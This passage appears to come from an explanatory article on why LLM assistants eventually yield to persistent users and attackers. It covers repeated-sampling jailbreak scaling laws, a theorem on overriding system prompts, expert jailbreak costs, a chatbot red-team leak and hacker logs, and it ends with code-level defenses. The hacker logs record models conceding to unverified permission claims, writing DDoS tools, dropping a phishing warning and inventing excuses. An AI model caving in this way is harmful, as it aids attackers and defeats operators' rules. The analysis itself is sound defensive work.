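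These findings seem to contradict the long decline that Salmani and Lewis measured. The results may differ partly because Parikh sent fixed messages and stopped after four, while Salmani and Lewis's simulated user could respond to what the model had said up to 50 times.

The kind of request also seems to matter. In *MedPRESS* (2026), a test in which patients push back against medical advice, models agreed with something unsafe in 5.9% of their first replies, 58.5% after a single follow-up about the patient's personal experience, and 75.7% by the last message. Parikh also saw late failures when the user wanted encouragement. Every model that supported a plan to quit work and day-trade, or took back its warning, did so at the third or fourth message.

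Asking repeatedly for a false doctor's note doesn't make the note any less false. But a patient who describes a personal experience offers what looks like new evidence, which a good adviser is supposed to consider. The kitchen shop has both kinds of rules. "Never offer more than 10% off" leaves little to argue about, while a fair refund for a scratched machine depends on the customer's account of the damage. If the pattern holds for operators' rules, persistence would help more with the refund than with the discount.

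Turning on reasoning also cut Grok's rate in the Cisco test by about half, to 43.5%, which was still among the highest. A model can resist pressure without refusing everything. Asif and colleagues paired their attacks with closely matched requests that the policies allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 were about equally hard to push into a prohibited action, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed 95% of the allowed requests and Claude Opus 4.6 only 74%.

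Salmani and Lewis recommend safeguards that track the whole conversation, detect when a user returns to the same forbidden goal, and respond more firmly each time, but they didn't test one. The nearest evidence comes from Kariyappa and Suh, whose check of each new message still let through more than half of the adaptive attacks that had worked on GPT-5.3.

The first concession is therefore the most important one to prevent. If the kitchen assistant holds at 10%, each later reply follows a record of refusals, and the shopper has to find a new argument. If it offers 12% to end an awkward exchange, the shopper learns that the limit can move, and the offer stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. Withdrawing the offer in the next reply might repair some of the damage. Salmani and Lewis say future tests should measure recovery after a partial concession, among other things.

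## How many attempts does it take, and is success certain in the end?

A shopper who fails to talk the kitchen assistant into 30% off can close the chat, open a new one and send the same message. The second reply may differ from the first, because the software picks a model's words partly at random. If every try has some chance of working, enough tries make success very likely. But that chance varies enormously between requests, and for some it may be so close to zero that no realistic number of tries would be enough.

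### Why the same request can fail and then succeed

At each step, the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. If "Sorry" has a 99% chance of opening the reply and "Sure" has a 1% chance, about one reply in a hundred will start with "Sure", and the model will continue from there. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same message gets nearly the same reply every time.

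Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repeating a request word for word. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023. This tested the model's trained refusals, not an operator's rules. The model answered none of the requests when asked once. They then sent each request 100 times at the default temperature of a popular program for running open models. A second model, which judged how specific and convincing the replies were, found at least one real answer to half of the requests. An informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%.

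A cruder check, which counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 100%. Some of those replies were incoherent text that was neither a refusal nor a useful answer.

### The formula for repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single try works. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance that K of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, so the chance of at least one success is:

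1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% after one try, about 60% after 90 and about 98% after 400. The first success takes 100 tries on average, but 37% of attackers would still have none after 100.

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one try doesn't affect the next. Neither is true within a single conversation, where the model's earlier refusals and concessions influence its later replies. Opening a new chat for each try comes closer to meeting both assumptions, but a user who learns from the refusals may raise p, and the formula will then underestimate their chances.

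A count of attempts can overstate how many were distinct. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that in part of their experiment they had sent the same message 100 times to a model at temperature 0. This amounted to repeating a single try, so they had to rerun all their tests at a higher temperature.

### When the chance differs between requests

An operator might test an assistant with many forbidden requests, find that 1% of single tries succeed, and put p = 0.01 into the formula. The result can be badly wrong, because 1% is an average across requests. Suppose half of the requests have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0, meaning the model will never grant them. A test with one try per request can't distinguish this assistant from one where every request has p = 0.01.

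| Tries per request | Every request has p = 0.01 | Half have p = 0.02, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 90 | 60% | 42% |
| 400 | 98% | 50% |

In the last column, the success rate approaches 50% and stops there. More tries can't help with a request whose chance is zero.

The paid workers who attacked GPT-5-Mini-R made an average of 52 attempts per assignment, and about 0.4% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 19% of assignments, but they succeeded in only 12%. Their successes must have been concentrated in some assignments, perhaps because some rules were easier to break or some workers were better at breaking them.

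The gap was much wider in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who sent 100 harmful requests 100 times each to three small open models. The models used a defense called SAGE, which has the model assess a request before answering it. The third column below shows the result of applying the formula to each model's average.

| Model | Success per try | Requests answered within 100 tries, by the formula | Requests actually answered |
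|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 99% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 83% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 20% | 15% |

Qwen never answered 78 of the 100 requests, although its average would suggest that it would eventually answer most of them. Even the last column overstates the attacker's success, because the figures dropped to 24%, 8% and 1% when the researchers counted only answers with usable specifics. The Gemma result is also uncertain, since it comes from about 22 successes in 10,000 tries, and a second run produced answers to 8 requests instead of 15.

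For the same reason, the share of tries that a defense stops can be a poor guide to how many requests it keeps blocking over repeated tries. In another round of tests on Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of tries and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%, so SAGE failed about one-twentieth as often. But over 100 tries, SAGE let through answers to 12 requests and the classifier to 10. The counts were close because the classifier failed repeatedly on the same few requests, while SAGE's rarer failures were spread over a wider range.

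### From hundreds of tries to thousands

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured this growth over thousands of attempts. They sent each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, up to 10,000 times with small random changes to the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording, 41% within 100 altered tries and 78% within 10,000. Over 500 tries, altering the text worked on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating it unchanged, depending on the model.

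The researchers found that the results roughly fitted a *power law*. If S is the share of requests answered within K tries, then:

−log S = a · K⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants for each model. Once S is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unanswered. The two Claude figures imply that b is about 0.28, which makes progress slow. If the law continued to hold, a million tries per request would raise the success rate only to about 93%.

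The power law seems to contradict the formula for repeated attempts, under which failures disappear exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both can be true. On each separate request, the chance of continued failure did fall exponentially. The average fell more slowly because the easy requests dropped out early and left the hard ones. Suppose, for example, that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unanswered after K tries is then:

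∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴷ dp = 1 / (K + 1)

That leaves 10% after 9 tries and 1% after 99, so each further tenfold cut takes about ten times as many tries. In general, a power law appears when enough requests have a p very close to zero, and the more of these there are, the smaller b is. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the law because it had no such requests; every request succeeded within the permitted number of tries.

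This explanation also lets researchers predict success rates from fewer tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that p varies between requests according to a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fitted the curve to 100 tries per request and used it to predict the success rate after 1,000. Across three kinds of attack on two models, the predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average.

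A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12 points. It sets p to 0 for a request that failed all 100 times, but a request with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

Feng and colleagues also found that the best attack for one try may not be the best for many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but was doing better by the fifteenth try.

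The power law may not hold as the number of tries grows. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran up to 10,000 tries on each of 400 requests and found that the exponent kept rising, from 0.1 at the start to more than 2 after some hundreds of tries, so success came sooner than a power law fitted to the early tries would predict. Biroli instead models the difficulty of requests as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. When fitted to 100 tries and extended to 10,000, this model estimated the share of unanswered requests to within a factor of about 1.2 on two small Qwen models, while the Beta model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

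Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, ask what happens to the safest requests. They prove that, under an assumption about how common those requests are, the share still unanswered after many tries is proportional to:

K⁻ᵛ · e⁻ᵐᴷ

Here v is larger when nearly safe requests are rarer, and m depends on the safest requests. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, m is 0 and the share of failures falls slowly, as in a power law. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of succeeding, m is positive and the share falls exponentially. When v and m are both 0, the share settles at a constant, as in the example where half the requests have p = 0.

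The researchers saw signs of the exponential pattern when they used strong attacks on small models, while a stronger GPT model kept to the slower pattern. Biroli offers a less alarming explanation for the exponential pattern. Any test set has a hardest request, and after enough tries nearly all the remaining failures come from it. The chance that this one request still hasn't succeeded falls exponentially with the number of tries. In Biroli's data, the switch to the exponential pattern came later when the set contained more requests, so it reflected the size of the test rather than a property of the model.

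### Can the chance be exactly zero?

The Beta curve and the bell curve both give every request some chance of success above zero. Because of that assumption, extending either curve far enough will always predict 100% success, even though the data don't establish it. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a different kind of curve, which rises quickly and then levels off.

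Zhang and colleagues tried to allow for impossible requests by adding a group with p = 0 to the Beta model. The extended model didn't match the data they had fitted it to. For Llama, it gave 55% at 100 tries, where they had measured 67%. They drew no conclusion about what would happen beyond 100 tries.

More testing can narrow the estimate of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but can't prove that p is zero. After 100 failures in a row, an operator can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3%. Biroli found that up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded under stricter judging, but even 10,000 failures would be consistent with a p of about 0.03%.

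Over a long run of attempts, judging errors can also make a model look certain to fail when some of its recorded failures never happened. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in 1,000 as a success, 1,000 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In a blind check of one Qwen model's replies, people agreed with only 14% of the successes reported by Biroli's main automatic judge, and with 79% of those reported by a stricter one.

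The way models choose words doesn't settle whether a user will eventually succeed either. The calculation that turns a network's output into probabilities never gives a token exactly zero, so in principle any reply is possible. But many programs discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which can make a particular reply impossible. Even without that cutoff, the chance may be too small to matter in practice. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a person who tried once a minute, day and night, would need about 1,900 years on average.

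Success is certain in the end only if the request has a chance above zero of working on each try and the attacker has unlimited tries. None of these experiments measured that chance for an operator's own rule. It could well be higher than in the experiments, but the kitchen shop would have to test its own assistant to find out.

### A theorem about overriding a protective prompt

An attacker can also change the text instead of repeating it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, for any behavior a model has some chance of showing, some text will bring it out. People sometimes cite this as proof that every system prompt must fail, but the result depends on those assumptions.

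The theorem treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component, P₊, and a badly behaved one, P₋:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The number α is the weight of the bad component before anyone types anything. It can be tiny but not zero. The bad component must keep behaving badly whatever text comes before. The two components must also stay *distinguishable*, meaning that however long the text becomes, each new sentence written by the bad component is, on a logarithmic average, more than eᵝ times as likely under P₋ as under P₊.

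Text can then shift the balance between the components. After the model has read a text s, the odds that it will continue as the bad component are:

[α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

If α is one in a million and β is 3, each well-chosen sentence multiplies the odds by about 20, and five sentences are enough to make the bad component the more likely one. Training that made the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only two or three sentences to the attack, because the required length depends on the logarithm of α.

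A second theorem adds a protective prompt of n sentences at the start, like an operator's system prompt. It needs further assumptions, mainly that a protective sentence can't shift the balance by more than a certain amount, β′, on average, and that the size of these shifts doesn't vary too widely, which a number σ measures. With probability 1 − δ, there is then an overriding text of this many sentences:

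(1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/δ) + log 4] + (β′/β) · n + (σ/β) · √(n/δ) + 1

For long prompts, the term with n dominates, so the length of text needed to override a protective prompt grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Wolf and colleagues estimated β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50 for one behavior of Llama 2 13B chat. With log(1/α) = 30, the top of their estimated range, and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 21 sentences to override a 10-sentence prompt and 38 for a 20-sentence one. These are upper limits, so a shorter text might work. In their experiment, adding a protective prompt delayed the bad behavior by only about one sentence.

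The theorem implies that a longer system prompt makes an attacker write more but never makes the attack impossible. A related theorem shows that a user can get around a cap on message length by spreading the text over a conversation, although they then need more text in total to offset the model's own well-behaved replies.

It is much less clear whether real models meet the assumptions. Any model's behavior can be split mathematically into a better and a worse part. It is more demanding to assume that the parts stay distinguishable at any length, and nobody can extract them from a real model to check. As a stand-in for the worse part, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama to behave badly. The ordinary version began behaving badly after they fed it about three of the copy's sentences. This fits the theory, but it shows only that the mechanism can work on one older model, not that every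 model has to behave this way.

The theorem also treats the protective prompt and the attacker's words as one continuous text, with no role markers or instruction hierarchy. Training a model to rank its operator above its user might change the numbers a great deal. The theorem shows that an overriding text exists, but not how many tries a person would need to find it. The researchers could generate such a text with a badly behaved model, which a shopper arguing with the kitchen assistant doesn't have.

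### What a limit on attempts does

An operator can't easily measure α or β, but it can control K. Suppose the kitchen shop closes an account after 20 forbidden requests. With p = 0.01, an attacker succeeds within 20 tries about 18% of the time, so they need five or six accounts on average. That number grows quickly as p falls.

| Chance per try | Success within 20 tries | Accounts needed on average |
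|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 500 |

Even with the limit, an attacker at p = 0.01 still needs 100 tries on average, whether they make them from one account or several. The limit adds the trouble of opening new accounts, which is little protection if a new account takes ten seconds and an email address. If the shop's assistant works without a login, an attacker may only need to reload the page.

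A stricter limit slows attackers more but also locks out more honest customers. Suppose the shop's software wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages, and a talkative customer sends 30. If one flag closes an account, the shop will lock out 26% of such customers. If it takes three flags, the share falls to about 0.3%, and an attacker who gets three tries per account at p = 0.01 still needs about 34 accounts. But this assumes that the software recognizes every attempt, since those it misses don't count toward the limit.

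Limits on each account also don't stop attackers from sharing what they learn. But when Hughes and colleagues sent messages again that had worked once, they worked only about 20% of the time, which is a serious drawback for someone who needs an attack to work every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures this stricter kind of success, in which all k tries must work. If each try works with probability p, the chance of that is pᵏ, so at p = 0.2, three tries in a row all work less than 1% of the time.

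A shopper needs to succeed only once to get a discount above the shop's limit. If somebody posts a message that gets 30% off one time in five, anyone who copies it has a 99% chance of success within 20 tries, so the limit no longer protects the shop much.

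## Why is a casual user stopped while a motivated attacker gets through?

A shopper who wants 30% off an espresso machine might ask the assistant twice, mention a birthday, and give up. A determined attacker might send hundreds of messages, each more likely to work than the shopper's because the attacker knows more about how models fail. An assistant can therefore refuse almost every casual user and still give in to most determined attackers.

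### Three tries and five hundred

Suppose a casual user makes three tries, each with a 0.5% chance of working, and a determined user makes 500, each with a 2% chance. The formula for repeated attempts gives these chances of at least one success:

| | 0.5% per try | 2% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tries | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| 500 tries | 92% | 99.996% |

With the invented numbers in this example, the casual user has about a 1.5% chance of succeeding, while the determined user has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of failing. The number of tries matters more here than their quality. An unskilled person who made 500 tries would succeed 92% of the time, but an expert who stopped after three would succeed only 6% of the time. More tries don't help if an approach has no chance of working, so the attacker would have to find another.

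Most people treat a refusal from the assistant like one from an employee and assume it reflects what the shop allows. People who know that the software picks words partly at random treat it as the result of a single try. They also learn more from the refusal's wording, and they can use software to send messages and sort the replies, so they can make 500 tries without typing each one.

Success also has to be worth the time it takes. Raising the discount from the permitted 10% to 30% saves $80 on a $400 machine. If each try takes one minute and has a 0.5% chance of working, a shopper would need 200 minutes on average, and few people would spend that long to save $80. At a 2% chance, the average would be 50 minutes. A reseller who wanted 50 machines would save $4,000 and might be willing to spend a weekend on it. Other people do it for fun, as many visitors to the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot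 apparently did.

A low success rate can still produce many bypasses. If a million casual users each made three tries at 0.5%, about 15,000 of them would succeed. At $80 per bypass, the kitchen shop would lose $1.2 million. Most customers never ask for anything forbidden, so a real shop would need many more than a million visitors to lose that much. But an operator who worries only about experts may overlook the larger number of casual users who succeed by luck.

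### How long an expert needs

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI systems, has the clearest measurements of expert effort. The institute's experts pose as attackers and look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single jailbreak that gets answers to a wide range of requests that a company's policies forbid. By the time of the report, they had found one for every system they tested, and the answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. These tests covered makers' safeguards against dangerous misuse, not operators' rules.

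In tests of biological misuse requests on two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break the other. In the 10-minute test, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public. The longer test required a new universal jailbreak, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop something similar. A casual user who made a plain request to each system might have got two similar refusals and been unable to tell that one system took about 40 times as long to break.

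Seven hours was also close to the best case for a defender. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended topics, and the experts often broke the same company's safeguards on other topics much faster. Some systems even answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Protection varies by topic partly because a company may add a separate monitoring model that looks for only one kind of misuse. Some dangerous topics also have few innocent uses, so the company can block them without affecting many honest users.

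For both reasons, an ordinary operator's rule is more like the lightly defended topics. No model maker has built a monitor for the kitchen shop's discount limit, and honest customers ask about discounts all the time. An expert might therefore need minutes rather than hours to get past the limit. This is an inference, since UK AISI didn't test rules of this kind. Some newer models have also had much more training in following operators, which may make the rule harder to bypass.

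Choosing a more capable model doesn't reliably solve the problem. UK AISI compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. Capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Parikh found a correlation about twice as strong between capability and resistance to an insistent user.

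The two studies used different models and requests, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast makes sense. Casual users mostly just insist, and a capable model may be better at recognizing that. The competitors were looking for weaknesses, and UK AISI concludes that a system's resistance to such attacks depends mainly on how much work its maker has put into defenses.

### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

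*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that recombined them automatically. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, asking for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other things. The estimate assumes that the attacker has the toolkit.

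An attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and one that worked only on cyberattacks cost $24. An attack on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and makes little effort beyond running it. An expert who could study and improve the attacks that partly worked would probably find more jailbreaks. On some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also deliberately left some attacks out of the tests, so $14,000 isn't a guaranteed minimum.

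These figures don't apply to a shopper who wants 30% off an espresso machine, because a universal jailbreak has to work on many different dangerous requests and the shopper needs only one reply. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can also go to whichever model is easiest to break, which is why FAR.AI says the security of the whole field depends on its weakest models. The shopper can get the kitchen shop's discount only from that shop's assistant, so the model the shop rents matters much more than the weakest one on the market.

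### Newer models and better-informed experts

FAR.AI's toolkit didn't break GPT-5.6 Sol's defenses, but human experts did break GPT-5.6's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding a software flaw and developing a way to exploit it. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected that more testing would turn up similar ones.

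These experts had information that ordinary attackers don't. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that checked for violations, and they saw immediately how its classifiers had labeled each message. They could therefore tell which part of the defense had stopped them and work on getting past it, while a shopper learns only that the assistant refused. The fixes may also explain some of the difference from FAR.AI's results, because FAR.AI published them after the launch.

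UK AISI took about six hours to break the safeguards of the earlier GPT-5.5, Digital Today reports. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms, hired to attack the company's next flagship model and its safeguards, found no jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get around the policies without making the model much worse at the task. OpenAI's own staff, who could see the model's reasoning and the internal policies that outside attackers can't, did find new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. The company added protections against them. The section on this testing gives no jailbreak result from UK AISI, so the findings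 can't be compared directly with the hours that UK AISI's experts needed for GPT-5.6.

The same system card also reports a test of attacks on operators' rules. OpenAI uses an attacking model called GPT-Red to write messages in which a user tries to override a system or developer instruction, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of these attempts. If every attempt had a 0.01% chance of success, an attacker making 500 attempts would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with near certainty in the example with a 2% chance per attempt.

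That is a large improvement, but a kitchen shop can't assume it would get the same protection. OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model against this kind of attacker. The attacker could control only one message, so the tests didn't include a long argument. The 99.99% is an average, and some rules may be much easier to break than others. Many shops also use cheaper models.

A newer version can also be weaker in some respects. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that OpenAI released that November. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, the early version rarely refused the requests in one test of dangerous biology, whereas earlier models had refused them more often under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards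 had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have blocked the requests that the model failed to refuse. The kitchen shop has no such classifier to enforce its discount limit, so if a new version became worse at keeping the limit, customers would get discounts beyond it.

OpenAI's defenses also rely on the length of a serious cyberattack, which takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks because, it argues, an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would have to put in far more effort and would get worse results. This doesn't help the shop, because a user needs only one exchange to get a discount.

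### The 131st attempt

These tests mostly targeted models and their makers' safeguards, but the security company Quarkslab tested a business's own assistant. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how a customer hired the company to attack a support chatbot before its release. The testers made more than 200 attempts, and the first 129 failed. Those 129 used a range of techniques, but they all asked the assistant for information about itself.

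The testers then changed their approach and got their first leak on attempt 131. By the end, they had obtained the assistant's internal structure, its requests to tools, the output of its safety classifier, and procedures written for support staff, but not the text of the system prompt.

A casual user would have stopped long before attempt 131, and so would many fairly stubborn ones. But the testers seem to have succeeded because they changed their approach, not through luck or repetition. After 129 failures, they could say with 95% confidence that their average chance per try was below about 2.3%. The same sorts of questions might have taken hundreds more tries or never worked. The new approach had a much better chance, and they thought of it because they knew how such assistants are built. They had even learned from the assistant's replies which software framework it used.

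The testers also had tools that helped them keep trying. One program sent series of prompts and ran whole conversations, and the testers checked the replies for anything unusual. They then repeated the promising messages by hand in new sessions until the messages worked reliably. After finding the weakness, they needed only a small script to collect the assistant's documents, one subject at a time.

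The operator had protected the system prompt well, but the attackers found other valuable information. If the kitchen shop moved the supplier's price of $260 from its system prompt to its inventory program, the assistant might keep its instructions secret and still reveal the price when it looked up the machine. El Yadini attributes the leak to how the chatbot passed on internal data, not to the framework, and recommends a fix outside the system prompt. The testers examined only one customer's chatbot, running on a model they couldn't identify, so the exercise doesn't show how often such leaks happen.

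### Attackers who just said they had permission

Logs from actual criminals suggest that skill often isn't decisive, although the Quarkslab testers who succeeded were professionals. Cisco's Talos group read logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed and found no elaborate tricks for fooling the models (*Keep going bro you've got this*, August 2026). Most of the time, the hackers said they were allowed to do what they were asking about, and the models complied. Hackers of all skill levels appear in the logs, and they mostly used closed commercial models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

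In one case, a person with little understanding of programming claimed to be testing the defenses of their own home network. After some questions about the target, the model wrote tools for flooding a server with traffic. The person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, and the model objected repeatedly as the real purpose became clearer, but it had already supplied the basic tools.

In another case, a model warned that a mass mailing was close to phishing. The user replied, without proof, that the recipients were former members of the website, and the model dropped its objection. It also made up an explanation for evidence that contradicted the user's claim.

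The models didn't always comply. Some required proof of authorization before testing a company's systems, and one refused to change anything on a live site regardless of any permission the user claimed. One attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to continue, then switched to one without safeguards.

Cisco Talos can't say how often attackers failed, because it studied hackers who accidentally left their logs exposed, and someone who gave up after three refusals would have left few logs to find. The models, mostly in coding tools, were also applying rules their makers had trained into them rather than an operator's discount policy.

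The rules probably explain part of this. A security tester may legitimately attack a system if its owner agrees, so a true claim of permission would change the right answer, but the model usually can't check whether the claim is true. An operator creates the same weakness by writing a rule with an exception that users can simply claim. If the kitchen shop's system prompt lets staff see supplier prices, the assistant has to decide whether to believe a shopper who claims to work there.

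Skill still made a big difference to what the hackers achieved after a model had agreed to help. Cisco Talos found that novices could produce working malicious tools, but that these were limited and the novices struggled to fix or improve them. Skilled users built sophisticated systems for breaking into networks. The kitchen shopper doesn't need that skill. If the shop honors the assistant's offer of 30% off, beginners and experts who get past the rule end up with the same discount.

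The evidence suggests that skill matters mainly against the best-defended systems, where experts needed hours and a novice would probably need much longer. Almost anyone willing to keep trying or tell a plausible lie may get past weaker ones. The paid workers who attacked GPT-5-Mini-R had no special qualifications, but some of them got it to break its rules.

### How a beginner gets an expert's results

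A beginner can also use a bypass that an expert has already found, without understanding why it works. The expert who broke a system for UK AISI in 10 minutes used a weakness that somebody else had made public. Some of the successful attacks on FAR.AI's leaderboard used parts that a person could find on public forums and code sites in about 15 minutes. If an expert spends seven hours finding a bypass and 1,000 people copy it, the work comes to about 25 seconds per person.

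Automation can replace some of the expert's judgment as well as the typing. FAR.AI's toolkit combined known techniques without a person having to think of each combination. The most advanced automation still requires expertise, however. The attack in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) beat two of the strongest deployed defenses but took months to develop. Even with help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it.

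Published attacks also go out of date. OpenAI tested its models, without their other safeguards, on a fixed set of messages that attacking models had written to defeat earlier versions of GPT. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the messages seeking high-risk biological help, while GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. Half of the messages came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so the newer model had learned more than a list of known attacks. An operator that keeps using an older model may not get this protection, even after the attacks become widely known.

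Model makers look hardest for attacks involving dangerous subjects, and they have teams to fix the ones they find. They are unlikely to hear about a message that gets 30% off from one kitchen shop's chatbot. The same message may not work at a shop with different rules, but the general approach might, because many shops use the same model. If a customer posts the message on a bargain-hunting forum, it could keep working until the shop's owner notices the discounted sales.

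## What can protect what a system prompt cannot?

If a message that gets 30% off spreads on a bargain-hunting forum, the kitchen shop could add a sentence to its system prompt, but that might not work. It could also put the 10% limit in the checkout program. Software outside the model can enforce limits on prices, data and access this way. Rules about tone or good advice are much harder to enforce in software, because a person or another model has to judge what the words mean.

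### Is a system prompt a security control?

Security researchers mostly say that a system prompt alone is not enough to protect data or control sensitive tools. After overriding GPT-4o mini's instructions in 2024, Rehberger called system instructions "suggestions, rather than a security boundary". He advised developers not to depend on them alone for either purpose, and Willison repeated that advice on his blog.

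OpenAI's researchers consider the same training a powerful defense against several kinds of attack, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of one set of attempts to override its instructions.

These positions are mostly compatible. Rehberger asked whether an attacker could override the instructions at all, while OpenAI measured how often attackers did. He acknowledged some progress, such as overrides tending to wear off later in the conversation unless the attacker repeated them. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working. Rehberger also noticed that, in its announcement, OpenAI presented the training as a safety improvement and never used the word "security".

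The two sides still disagree about what an operator can safely build on a low failure rate. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and each success costs the kitchen shop $80, the average attempt costs it less than a cent, and the owner could reasonably ignore the problem. If a single success exposed every customer's address, the same rate would be much harder to accept. The rate also covers only the attacks OpenAI tried. Security engineers want a limit that also holds against new attacks, which no test of a model's behavior can guarantee.

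### Why the flaw may never be fixed

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

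David C's blog post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program that someone with less access tricks into using its access for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make an attack less likely and limit the damage. They should therefore assume that an attacker can directly control every tool the model can use, and ask what the worst result would be. The post's main example is hidden text in a job applicant's CV, but the argument applies equally to a haggling shopper.

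OWASP similarly says the real danger is that the application has put a secret in the system prompt or relies on the model to check permissions, not that the prompt leaks. In one of its examples, a bank's system prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000, and an attacker who reads it can look for a way around the limit. If the bank's own software rejected transactions over the limit, reading the prompt would help the attacker very little.

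### Checking the discount in code

Suppose the kitchen shop gives its assistant a tool for issuing coupons. The model can request any discount, but the tool rejects anything above 10%. This limit works equally well against a casual haggler and an expert, because even a shopper who fully controlled the model's requests couldn't get a coupon for more than 10%.

The check takes a few lines of code, but it makes the shop somewhat less flexible. If the owner wants to offer 15% off after a late delivery, a staff member has to approve it.

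The code can still check the wrong thing. A tool that looks at the discount on each item separately might miss a free $80 grinder with a $400 espresso machine. It should refuse any total below $432, which is 10% off the combined list price of $480. Two 10% coupons used together would take 19% off, so the checkout needs to apply the limit to the final price.

A checkout also can't stop the assistant from promising 30% off, and the small British shop had to cancel a large order because of such a promise. The kitchen shop could reduce this problem by having its software display every offer with a price from the checkout program, and by telling customers that no other offer counts. Some customers would still post screenshots of the assistant's promise.

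### Keeping the supplier's price away from the model

The shop can protect the $260 by removing it from everything the assistant reads. No message can then extract it from the assistant, although the assistant might make up a believable figure.

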